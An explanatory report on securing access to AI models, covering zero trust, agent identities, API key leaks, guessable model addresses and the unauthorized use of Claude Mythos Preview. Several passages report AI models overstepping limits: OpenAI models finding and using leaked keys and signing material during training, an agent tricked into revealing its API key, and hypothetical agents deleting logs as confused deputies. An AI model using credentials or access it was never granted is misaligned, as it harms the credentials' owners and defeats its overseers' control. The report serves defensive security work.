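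NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build example zero-trust systems from existing products, and describes them in a voluntary practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. The guide is meant to show how to build such a system, so it is evidence that the parts can work together, but it doesn't show that they stop attacks.

The US government has made zero trust a goal for its own networks. By 2020, federal agencies had been under pressure to move toward zero trust for more than a decade, and the defense department has set itself a deadline of 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Primer, Discovery Phase Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*. The National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 152 activities in the department's strategy into five phases, the first three of which lead to the department's "target level". The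 agency published Phases One and Two on January 30. They contain 36 and 41 activities respectively, according to Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026).

Those numbers give an idea of the work involved, but adoption is a weak measure of security because an agency could complete all 77 activities in the two phases without anyone knowing whether it had become harder to break into. None of these sources measures the effect on breaches well. A convincing study would compare similar organizations with and without zero trust, or the same organization before and after adopting it. Even a careful comparison would be hard to interpret, because organizations that adopt zero trust tend to replace old software and hire security staff at the same time, and many breaches never become public.

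The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on how it works and on individual incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports least privilege and checks at the resource, because narrow permissions stopped some of the intruders' requests, while a VPN key was enough to reach source code. We can't tell from this breach how much a full zero-trust program would have reduced the damage.

### Weak points, and what can be done about them

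**The identity system becomes the main target.** A server accepts a certificate or token if its signature matches the issuer's public key, so anyone who steals the issuer's private signing key can produce credentials that pass this test. OpenAI's models did this in July with key material they found in the package service. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator can change the policy engine's rules by mistake or on purpose, and that a compromised policy administrator can open connections that the policy forbids. Even read access to the rules is valuable to an attacker, because they show which accounts can reach the weights.

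Defenders can keep signing keys in hardware that produces signatures without releasing the key. They can also record each credential when they issue it and investigate any that appears without a record. The Jericho Forum's tenth commandment requires independent control of permissions and keys, including those of administrators, because otherwise there will always be a weak link at the top of the chain of trust. These measures make forgery harder to commit and easier to notice, but an intruder who controls the issuing service can request a credential from it, and the record will look normal. Like a perimeter, zero trust therefore lets defenders concentrate on guarding a small number of systems well, but the loss is severe if one of them fails.

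The decision system can also fail without an attacker. If it goes offline, nobody can open a new connection, and an entire company may stop working. Rose and colleagues recommend running copies of it in several places. For model weights, refusing requests until the system recovers is a safer default than letting everyone through, since a delayed training run does less harm than a stolen model.

**An authorized insider passes every check.** Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee, or an attacker with that employee's credentials and laptop, who can still open the employee database. They answer that the account's permissions limit the damage, and that an engine that compares requests with past behavior can flag unusual ones. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker for AI research, where reading very large files at odd hours is ordinary work. An engine strict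 enough to catch a patient thief would also interrupt many honest researchers. Companies can require a second person to approve the most sensitive requests.

**Old systems and computing clusters are hard to fit into a zero-trust design.** Some older software cannot communicate with a gateway of its own. Rose and colleagues suggest placing a group of such systems behind a shared gateway, though that gateway may not be able to protect each one individually.

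In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results many times a second, and checking each message against policy would halt the work. A company can instead check the job when it starts, check each request to read or write a checkpoint, and treat the machines running the job as one enclave. The enclave is then an implicit trust zone as large as the job. Separating each job's machines from those of other jobs keeps the zone from growing to the whole cluster, but an intruder inside a large training run may still be close to a complete set of weights.

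**Customers are outside the company's control.** The tenets apply to staff and partners but, according to Rose and colleagues, not directly to anonymous public services. A company can require registered customers to use a second factor and can look for odd patterns in their requests, such as a sudden wave from outdated browsers. But it cannot inspect a customer's laptop or decide which of the customer's employees should have access. Zero trust is therefore more useful for weights and internal endpoints than for a public endpoint.

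### Agents as requesters

AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, strain these designs because they are programs that act somewhat like employees. They choose which requests to make, instead of making the ones developers wrote into them as conventional programs do, and text in an email or on a web page can influence their choices. Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020, warning that software agents might face weaker authentication than people do, such as an API key where a person would need a second factor, and that an attacker might trick an agent into using privileges the attacker lacks.

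The most detailed official guidance so far is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, listed in a register that administrators regularly check against the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and an agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged action.

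The agencies also want a central policy decision for each request, and they give an invented example to explain why. A company deploys an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The system checks permissions once, at startup, and stores the result. An attacker then compromises a third-party scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent still relies on the old "allow" decisions, so it makes sensitive account changes, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A new decision for each request would have given the system a chance to refuse those changes.

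In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs along with the evidence in them. Checking the agent alone again would not prevent this, because it is allowed to delete files. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone with less authority. To prevent this, the policy engine has to identify the person the agent is acting for and check that person's permissions too. The guidance also calls for human approval of actions where a mistake would be serious, and for requests to delete logs to be held until a person has reviewed them. The designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

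Even with these controls, the agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices mature. An AI company whose agents can start training jobs or read checkpoints has already gone beyond that advice, so it has more reason to limit what each agent can access.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues ask how zero trust could apply to agents at all, and their questions show the limits of the established model. Least privilege depends on someone being able to list what a task requires, but an agent's actions may be impossible to predict when it starts. An agent may also combine several documents that its user is allowed to read into an answer that the user should not have. That would be a serious problem for algorithmic insights, which may be scattered across many harmless-looking files. Booth and colleagues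 focus on agents inside organizations, where administrators have more control, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for November 10 on NIST's next steps. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples. Until the guide is published, companies have to combine standards written for people and conventional programs, and decide how much authority an agent may inherit from the person it works for.

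## How keys and tokens grant access, and how they leak

Perimeter and zero-trust designs both depend on credentials. Most credentials are strings of text that are easy to issue and copy. Many of the publicly reported cases of unauthorized AI model use began with a copied credential.

### The life of a key

The law firm from the first section, whose software summarizes contracts, would handle its API key in six stages.

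1. Creation: An administrator at the firm requests a key on the AI company's website. The website generates a long random string and records which account it belongs to.
2. Scope: The administrator chooses what the key may do, such as which models it can use and how much it can spend.
3. Storage: The software needs the key for every request, so the firm puts it in a settings file or, better, in a secrets store that releases it only to approved programs.
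4. Use: The software attaches the key to each request, and the endpoint looks it up.
5. Rotation: From time to time the firm replaces the key. It creates a second one, gives it to the software, checks that no requests still use the first, and cancels the first.
6. Revocation: If the key leaks, the firm or the AI company marks it invalid, and the next request that uses it fails.

A token does the same job as a key. A system usually issues tokens automatically after a login and sets them to expire, while many API keys work until someone revokes them.

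Keys are too long to guess. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes the keys to its Azure cloud services as strings of 52 random numbers and letters. Even if the letters are all lower case, that allows about 10^81 different keys. Thieves therefore copy keys instead, and each place where a firm stores a key gives them another chance to copy it.

In the same document, Microsoft quotes its own advice that customers should replace API keys with its identity service for production systems, or else regenerate the keys regularly. But most Azure services use key-based authentication by default, so customers who never change the setting get the weaker option.

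### Credentials that a thief cannot simply copy

An API key is a bearer credential. The endpoint checks only that the string is valid, so anyone who copies the key can use it. To make a copied key useless, the endpoint must also require the requester to prove they hold a secret that the request does not reveal.

The usual method relies on a key pair. The requester signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce them. Three common designs build on this method.

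- A hardware security key is a small device for people who log in. The website sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the website's address. The private key never leaves the device, and a signature collected by a fake login page fails on the real site.
- Mutual TLS, described in the previous section, does the same for programs. A company can also tie a token to a program's certificate, so that the server rejects the token on any connection that presents a different certificate.
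- A proof-of-possession token contains a fingerprint of the program's public key. With each request, the program signs the address, the time and a number it uses only once. The endpoint compares the fingerprint, checks the signature and refuses repeats.

Someone who finds a proof-of-possession token in a log file cannot use it without the matching private key. They may be able to get the key too, because a private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as a token. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, although an intruder who controls the machine can still have the chip sign requests.

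A strong login also doesn't help much if it produces a weak token. LiteLLM makes software that many companies use to route requests to AI models. In October 2026 an intruder stole a token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, a platform where developers store and publish code. With the token, the intruder did not need to log in. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that GitHub had issued the token after a two-factor login and did not ask for the second factor again, even for sensitive actions.

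### Keys in public code

Developers often put a key in a settings file while testing a program and then publish the whole folder by mistake. Code platforms keep earlier versions of every file, so deleting the key from the latest version can leave it in the history.

An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed a key on GitHub in 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key worked for at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok and models that appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for secrets, alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which told the firm to use xAI's bug bounty program. The repository (the project's folder on GitHub) disappeared a few hours later. xAI did not comment, so the date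 the key stopped working is unknown, but it worked for at least 59 days after the first alert.

Another leak followed less than three months later, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published a key that gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, KrebsOnSecurity reported in July.

xAI was not unusually careless. For Wiz's *Exposure Report*, the security company looked in 2025 at the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It found working secrets from 65 percent of them. Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, covering old versions, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal projects. One company had leaked secrets despite having no public repositories and only 14 members on the platform.

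The percentage may overstate the danger, because Wiz sells security products and counts a company that leaked a minor password the same as one that leaked access to its models. But at least one leak was serious. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models. Hugging Face stores model files, so this token may have exposed weights, whereas the xAI keys were for an endpoint.

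LiteLLM's breach began with the same kind of mistake. On May 27, 2026, someone at the company published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. On October 10, 136 days later, an intruder used it to enter the platform, which stored the GitHub owner's token. On October 21, the intruder published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials.

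The malicious version was on the main download site for Python software for about two hours. In that time it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

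OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had searched GitHub for leaked keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). One model found and used a token for the email-testing service Mailinator, according to a notice described by Kenst (2026) in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*. Because software can search public code continuously, a leaked key that a criminal might have overlooked is less safe.

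### Keys held by suppliers

A company that keeps keys out of its own code can still lose keys it has stored with an outside service. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) describes an early example. Users run small applications on the company's Spaces service, and many had stored keys there. In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to Spaces and suspected that outsiders had read some of these keys. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and told users to replace their other keys.

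Leaks through suppliers had become regular by 2026. Between October 14 and 21, six suppliers of software tools and hosting told customers that secrets had leaked, according to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026). They included LiteLLM and the small hosting platform Zeabur. At Zeabur, an intruder used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. Hosting customers usually keep their API keys in these settings. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. The company had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed these tokens.

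Services that test and monitor AI applications are also attractive to attackers because they need their customers' keys to call the models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a breach that month at one such service, Comet. An intruder with a key from an inactive account without administrator rights used a flaw in the settings page to obtain 29 keys for AI providers. According to SecurityWeek, a breach at Braintrust, a similar service, affected at least one customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

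Stored prompts can contain keys as well. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent published a credential belonging to Together AI, which runs models for other companies. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts, then tested the secrets found in them.

Attackers can access some systems without a leaked key. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

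### What a leaked key is worth

A leaked key works until it expires or someone revokes it. Unless it is revoked, a thief can use a new 60-day key for 1,440 times as long as a new one-hour token. The ratio is the same, on average, for credentials stolen at a random point in their lifetimes.

Quick revocation shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key. If the owner cancels a 60-day key three days after it is stolen, the thief has access for three days instead of up to 60. But this depends on someone noticing the theft, and people have a poor record of doing so.

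| Credential | What it opened | Period | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI key, 2025 | At least 60 private or fine-tuned models | At least 59 days from first alert to last confirmed working | 1,416 |
| METR key, 2026 | Public models | About three weeks of use by thieves | About 500 |
| TiDB Cloud service account, 2026 | Internal data of a database company | 28 days of copying, September 9 to October 7 | 672 |
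| LiteLLM master key, 2026 | An agent platform and, through it, the company's code | 136 days from publication to the intruder's entry | 3,264 |

The periods measure different things, and the cases came to light because something went wrong. Still, a one-hour token lifetime would have made each period hundreds of times shorter, unless the thief could obtain fresh tokens.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page (METR, 2026). A flaw in the researcher's AI-written application silently turned the login off. An attacker found the machine, got an agent to reveal its API key and used about $600,000 worth of model access in three weeks, or roughly $1,200 an hour. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a faster loss at a three-person company that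 normally paid $180 a month. In February 2026, thieves with a stolen key to Google's Gemini models ran up about $82,000 there in two days, or about $1,700 an hour.

At those rates, a stolen one-hour token would cost its owner one or two thousand dollars, provided the thief could not renew it. METR's attacker had also installed a separate login key on the machine, and so could have returned every hour for a new token. Short lifetimes are a good defence when keys leak through published code, old logs or suppliers' databases.

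A credential's scope determines what a thief can do with it while it still works. METR keeps separate credentials for public models and for sensitive ones, such as unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. The researcher had access only to public models, so in three weeks of unnoticed theft, the attacker got only what a paying customer could have bought. The xAI employee's key, by contrast, gave access to dozens of private models for 59 days.

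A key can also gain access to more services after it is created. For years, developers put Google keys for services like Maps in public web pages, where exposing them did little harm. When a project's owner turned on Gemini, the project's existing keys began to work for Gemini too. Researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 such live keys exposed in public.

### The trade in stolen access

People with stolen keys can sell access to the models those keys unlock. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles in the group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, often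 at several price levels, and users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Buyers' requests went through a relay server that added a stolen key, so the requests reaching Microsoft's endpoint appeared to come from the customer who owned the key.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize one of the group's websites. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its announcement, Microsoft attributed the credentials to public sources, but in the complaint it filed that day, it said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. The customers may have published some by accident and lost others in break-ins. The lawsuit may deter others, but revoking a key takes seconds, and Microsoft sued about five months after the discovery.

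Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for access to language models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that Google's investigators have helped victims including banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies on several continents.

### Defences, and how well they work

Secret scanners search code for strings that look like keys. A scanner can block an upload if it runs before publication, but afterwards it can only report the leak, and the report has to reach someone who acts on it. In the xAI case, GitGuardian's scanner found the key, but the key stayed valid for two months. Almost half of Wiz's leak warnings to AI companies either failed to arrive or got no reply.

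Automatic revocation cancels a leaked key without waiting for a reply. After the Spaces breach, Hugging Face expanded its system for automatically finding and cancelling leaked tokens. The system still misses some, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models found 14 working tokens in a public dataset. Cancelling a key without warning can also stop a customer's product, but this is usually less harmful than leaving a key active when strangers can already read it.

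Spending limits work even if nobody notices the theft. A cap of $1,000 a month would have left the company in the Gemini case more than five times its normal budget and prevented almost 99 percent of the charges. METR could not set a cap because the AI company that issued its key did not offer one at the time. The AI company had also given METR free access, so there was no bill that could have revealed the theft. Caps are less useful to organizations whose normal usage is large and irregular. Neither a cap nor a limit on requests per minute does much to protect a restricted model, because an attacker might want only a few hundred cheap requests.

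To detect unusual use, an organization must know what its normal use looks like. METR often runs evaluations that consume huge amounts of text, and its staff had grown used to error messages about exceeded limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show refused requests to all users. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, reduced false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner and narrowed their permissions. AI providers can sometimes detect unusual use that their customers miss, as when a provider alerted Comet.

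Reliable figures on how many thefts these measures prevent are hard to find. In individual cases, the defences that worked best didn't depend on anyone reacting. METR's separate credentials limited the damage during three weeks when nobody noticed anything. Warnings failed at xAI, and human follow-up failed at LiteLLM.

### Why shared accounts are worse

Suppose twelve engineers share one key. If the key is used for strange requests, the log shows only the shared account, so investigators can't tell whose copy leaked or whether one of the twelve is responsible. Revoking the key would interrupt everyone's work, so a manager may be tempted to wait for certain evidence. An engineer who leaves the company may keep a copy, and the only way to disable it is to replace the key for everyone.

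In 2024, Hugging Face removed organization-wide tokens from Spaces, saying the change made access easier to trace and audit. It also made tokens with individually chosen permissions the default. In 2026, OpenAI's research workloads still shared a credential.

The remedy for a shared account is a separate key for each person and program. If an AI provider issues only one key per customer, the customer can keep that key in a gateway such as LiteLLM and have the gateway issue individual keys to staff. Each staff key can have its own limits and be revoked without affecting other users. But the gateway then holds the company's most valuable key, and running it with a default master key would be worse than sharing an account.

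### Do short lifetimes cause outages?

Engineers have a reasonable objection to short-lived credentials. A 60-day training run with one-hour tokens needs 1,440 renewals. If each renewal has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and a failure stops the run, the chance of an interruption is about 13 percent. After a few interruptions, staff will look for a way around the system, such as a permanent key in a private file, and that key will probably have no owner and no limit.

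LiteLLM relaxed an inconvenient approval rule under similar pressure. Normally, a release needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes faster. The intruder had stolen tokens from several staff members and used two of them. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the original rule anyway, so the shortcut made the attack harder to notice but did not cause it.

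Renewing tokens early addresses much of the objection to short lifetimes. A program that renews its one-hour token after 30 minutes has another 30 minutes to retry, so one failed attempt does no harm. An outage of the issuing service can still be a problem. A company that fears outages of several hours can issue 12-hour tokens and renew them after six. Shortening a token's lifetime from 60 days to 12 hours removes more than 99 percent of the exposure window, and shortening it further to one hour removes most of the rest. One-hour tokens may be worth the trouble for the weights of an unreleased model but not for a test account.

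Permanent keys also cause outages, and at worse times. After its October breach, the hosting platform Railway paused all deployments and told every customer to replace every stored secret. LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organization and began revoking every token it had. A company that automatically replaces its credentials every day knows where they are and that its programs keep working when they change. Zeabur replaced its credentials by hand after a breach and missed the most important tokens.

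## Secret and guessable web addresses

A web address can work as a credential. Many services open a shared document for anyone who has the link, without requiring a login. Companies rely on secrecy less deliberately when they put an unfinished product online and assume that no outsider will find it. The outsiders who used Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly found it by guessing its online location.

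### Unannounced addresses and capability URLs

An unannounced address is an ordinary address that its owner has not told the public about. A company might put its next model at an address that ends in the model's name, so that engineers can remember it easily. Such an address is not designed to be hard to guess, and it may already appear in a file that the company publishes for other reasons. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) gives the example of Apple, whose website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch in 2018 through its sitemap, a public file that lists a site's pages for search engines.

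A capability URL is a web address that gives access to anyone who knows it, and is long and random enough to be hard to guess. Password-reset links work this way, as do documents shared with "anyone who has the link". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published draft guidance in 2014 titled *Good Practices for Capability URLs*. A big advantage of capability URLs is that the recipient needs no account, so sharing a file takes seconds.

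AI developers use capability URLs to move large files. Cloud storage services can issue a signed link, which opens a particular file until a set time and contains a signature that the service can verify. An engineer might use one to send a checkpoint to a machine that has no account with the storage service. Anyone who obtains the link can download the same weights until it expires.

With either kind of address, the server checks only whether the address is valid, not who is making the request. A capability URL can be as hard to guess as an API key. An unannounced address lacks that protection, though people who rely on it may feel just as safe.

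### The arithmetic of guessing

The usual random identifier in a capability URL has 128 bits, six fixed and 122 random, which allows 2^122, or about 5 × 10^36, values. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10^20 years. Even if a service had a billion live addresses, an attacker guessing at that rate would need about 170 billion years on average to find one.

Suppose a company builds the address of each model from a name, a version label and a date. An outsider who has seen older addresses might consider four names, five labels and 30 dates plausible, which makes 600 candidates. At one guess per second, trying them all takes ten minutes, and finding the right one takes five on average. Once the company announces the name, 150 candidates remain, and trying them all takes two and a half minutes.

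| Address | Possible values | All of them at one guess a second | All of them at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name that follows a known convention | 600 | 10 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Five random letters and digits | 916 million | 29 years | 15 minutes |
| Six random letters and digits | 57 billion | 1,800 years | 16 hours |
| 122 random bits | 5 × 10^36 | 10^29 years | 10^23 years |

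Letters in the table may be upper or lower case. The two middle rows describe short links, in which a service replaces a long address with a brief code. For *Gone in Six Characters* (2016), Georgiev and Shmatikov tried 100 million random six-character codes at the link shortener Bitly, and 42 percent led to a real page. Of those, 19,524 led to files or folders on Microsoft's storage service OneDrive, about one for every 5,000 guesses. The full OneDrive addresses had long random parts, but guessing the short code was enough to reach them.

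Some of the folders also allowed strangers to add or change files. Since OneDrive copies files to its users' computers, an attacker could have used these folders to spread malicious software. Google lengthened the codes in its map links to 11 or 12 characters after the researchers reported a similar problem with them. Twelve random letters and digits allow about 3 × 10^21 values, too many to search through.

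A company can also slow the guessing. If it blocks an account for the day after ten wrong guesses, trying all 600 candidates from one account takes up to 60 days. But a group can split the guesses among several accounts, and an attacker who tries the most likely names first may need only a few attempts. A limit on guesses therefore gives the company time to notice an attack on a guessable address. The limit is hardly necessary if the address is truly random.

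The address must also be random. Some identifiers look random but contain their creation time and a number identifying the machine that made them, so someone who has seen one can narrow down the others. Leach, Mealling and Salz, who wrote the 2005 internet standard for these identifiers, warned developers not to assume that they are hard to guess, and not to grant access to anyone just for having one.

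### How random addresses leak

Nobody will guess a good capability URL, but people and programs often copy addresses. Software usually treats an API key as a secret and may redact it from logs, but treats an address as routine information, so an address can spread further than a key of the same length.

- Web servers normally log every address that visitors request. Monitoring services and company web filters may keep their own copies, and many more people can read these logs than can open a secrets store.
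- Browsers save addresses in their history and may copy the history to a person's other devices. Browser extensions can often read it too.
- When someone follows a link, the browser can tell the new site which page they came from, in a line called the referrer header. Major browsers now give other sites only the name of the previous site by default, but a site can change that setting, and older browsers may send the full address.
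- Developers paste links into code and instructions, and then publish them.
- An encrypted site needs a certificate, and public records list nearly all new certificates so that people can spot false ones. The records show the site's name, which is the part of the address before the first single slash. A company that creates a new site name for each secret model may therefore announce the name itself, whereas a random string after the slash stays out of the records.

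Microsoft's AI researchers put a signed link in a public GitHub repository so that people could download open-source models for image recognition. Wiz reported in 2023 that the link opened the whole storage account, not just the intended files. It exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The link also gave permission to change and delete files and was due to expire in 2051. An outsider could have tampered with the models that others were downloading.

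The W3C draft recommends encrypted connections, expiry dates and a way for owners to cancel an address. It also advises against putting third-party scripts or links to other sites on pages with capability URLs, since both can leak the address. These measures would have made Microsoft's link far less dangerous, but anyone who obtains a link before it expires or is cancelled can still use it. Capability URLs suit a password reset that works once within an hour, but they are a poor choice for a model that dozens of people will use for months, because each of them will have the address in a log, a script or a chat message.

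### Checking each person and each object

The standard fix is to use the address only to locate a resource and to check permission separately, which developers call per-object authorization. For example, when a customer of an AI company sends a request to a restricted model, the server checks whether that customer is allowed to use it.

1. The server authenticates the customer, using a key or a login.
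2. It reads which model the request names.
3. It looks for an entry that allows this customer to use this model.
4. If there is no entry, it refuses, even though the customer's key is valid and the model exists.
5. It gives the same reply that it would give for a model that does not exist, and logs the attempt.

The fifth step keeps the server from confirming a guessed model name. If it returned "not found" for wrong names and "not allowed" for right ones, an outsider could learn the names of unreleased models without having access to them. Many endpoints also provide a list of available models, which should show each customer only the models they may use.

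Developers often get the third step wrong. They check that a customer has logged in and then return whatever object the customer requests. OWASP, a nonprofit that studies software security, ranked this error first on its 2019 and 2023 lists of security risks for programming interfaces. The error is easy to miss in testing because testers who follow the ordinary menus request only objects in their own accounts.

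The entry in step 3 should name a person where possible. If a contractor firm has a single entry for all its staff, the server can confirm only that the firm may use the model. Maintaining individual entries takes work, particularly when testers change models every few weeks, and an administrator under pressure may give a whole group access to every model under test. The group can then use a new model as soon as someone switches it on.

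### The store that revealed Mythos in March

The public learned about Claude Mythos from Anthropic's content management system, the software it used to prepare and publish pages on its website. On March 26, 2026, Fortune reported that the system held close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages, and that anyone could retrieve them without a login.

The software made each uploaded file public unless the user chose otherwise, and typically gave it a public address. Random addresses would not have protected the files, because outsiders could query the system to find out which files it contained. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately located the material. It included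 a draft blog post that named the model and described its hacking abilities, as well as plans for a private retreat for chief executives.

Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It told Fortune that the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Nobody has suggested that the store held weights or gave access to a model. But keeping files private by default would have prevented the exposure, since someone would have had to make each of the 3,000 files public on purpose.

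The leak also revealed the name "Claude Mythos" to outsiders 12 days before the model's restricted release. No published account says that the Discord group relied on the leaked draft, and Anthropic's announcement included the name anyway.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but judged it too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company instead offered the model to selected organizations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, these were a dozen launch partners and around 40 others.

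Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on one unnamed person and documentation its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that this evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

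The forum was a private channel on Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies have left exposed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the passages of Bloomberg's report that explain how the group got in.

One member had worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, which gave them permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group then made "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said a breach at Mercor, another company that works with AI developers, had revealed details of this format.

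In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, the request-routing software described in the previous section, in an attack separate from the one in October. The code collected credentials from the companies that installed it. One of the companies affected was Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data and whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

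A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal chat messages and support tickets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The kind of data Lapsus$ described could easily include the addresses of Anthropic's models, but neither Mercor nor Anthropic has said that it did. The claim that the two breaches are linked depends on Bloomberg's source.

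On April 22, Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendors' environments. It had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The statement did not confirm that the group had used Mythos. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to develop its models.

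| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations on April 7 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic investigated possible access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic's statement |
| The group could use the model in April | Screenshots and a live demonstration that Bloomberg saw |
| The group got in on April 7 and used the model regularly afterwards | Bloomberg's source |
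| A member's contract work supplied the entry | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic's mention of a vendor is consistent with it |
| The group guessed the location from details in the Mercor breach | Bloomberg's source alone |
| The group avoided hacking tasks and built simple websites | Bloomberg's source alone |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source alone |
| The vendor's name, the exact location, the type of credential and the date the access ended | Nobody has published these |

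The source seems to have been the contractor, because Bloomberg's wording attributes the vendor access to the person who described it. A participant knows how the group got in, but also has reason to exaggerate its skill and play down any harm. The demonstration makes the central claim hard to doubt, but it is much weaker evidence of what the group did with the model in the two weeks before.

News reports also differ over what the group guessed. The passages from Bloomberg use the phrase "online location", which The Next Web changed to "URL". *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of the software company RunSafe Security, who describes access "by just changing a model name". Both versions are possible. Many AI companies receive requests for all their models at one address, and each request includes the model's name. Guessing a name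 would then have the same effect as guessing an address, and the same check would stop both.

Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who connect the activity to an external development platform rather than the system that serves Anthropic's ordinary customers. Their account fits the company's statement and suggests that the missing check was on a platform for testing models, where administrators often give testers broad access so they can start quickly.

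### Which check would have stopped the group

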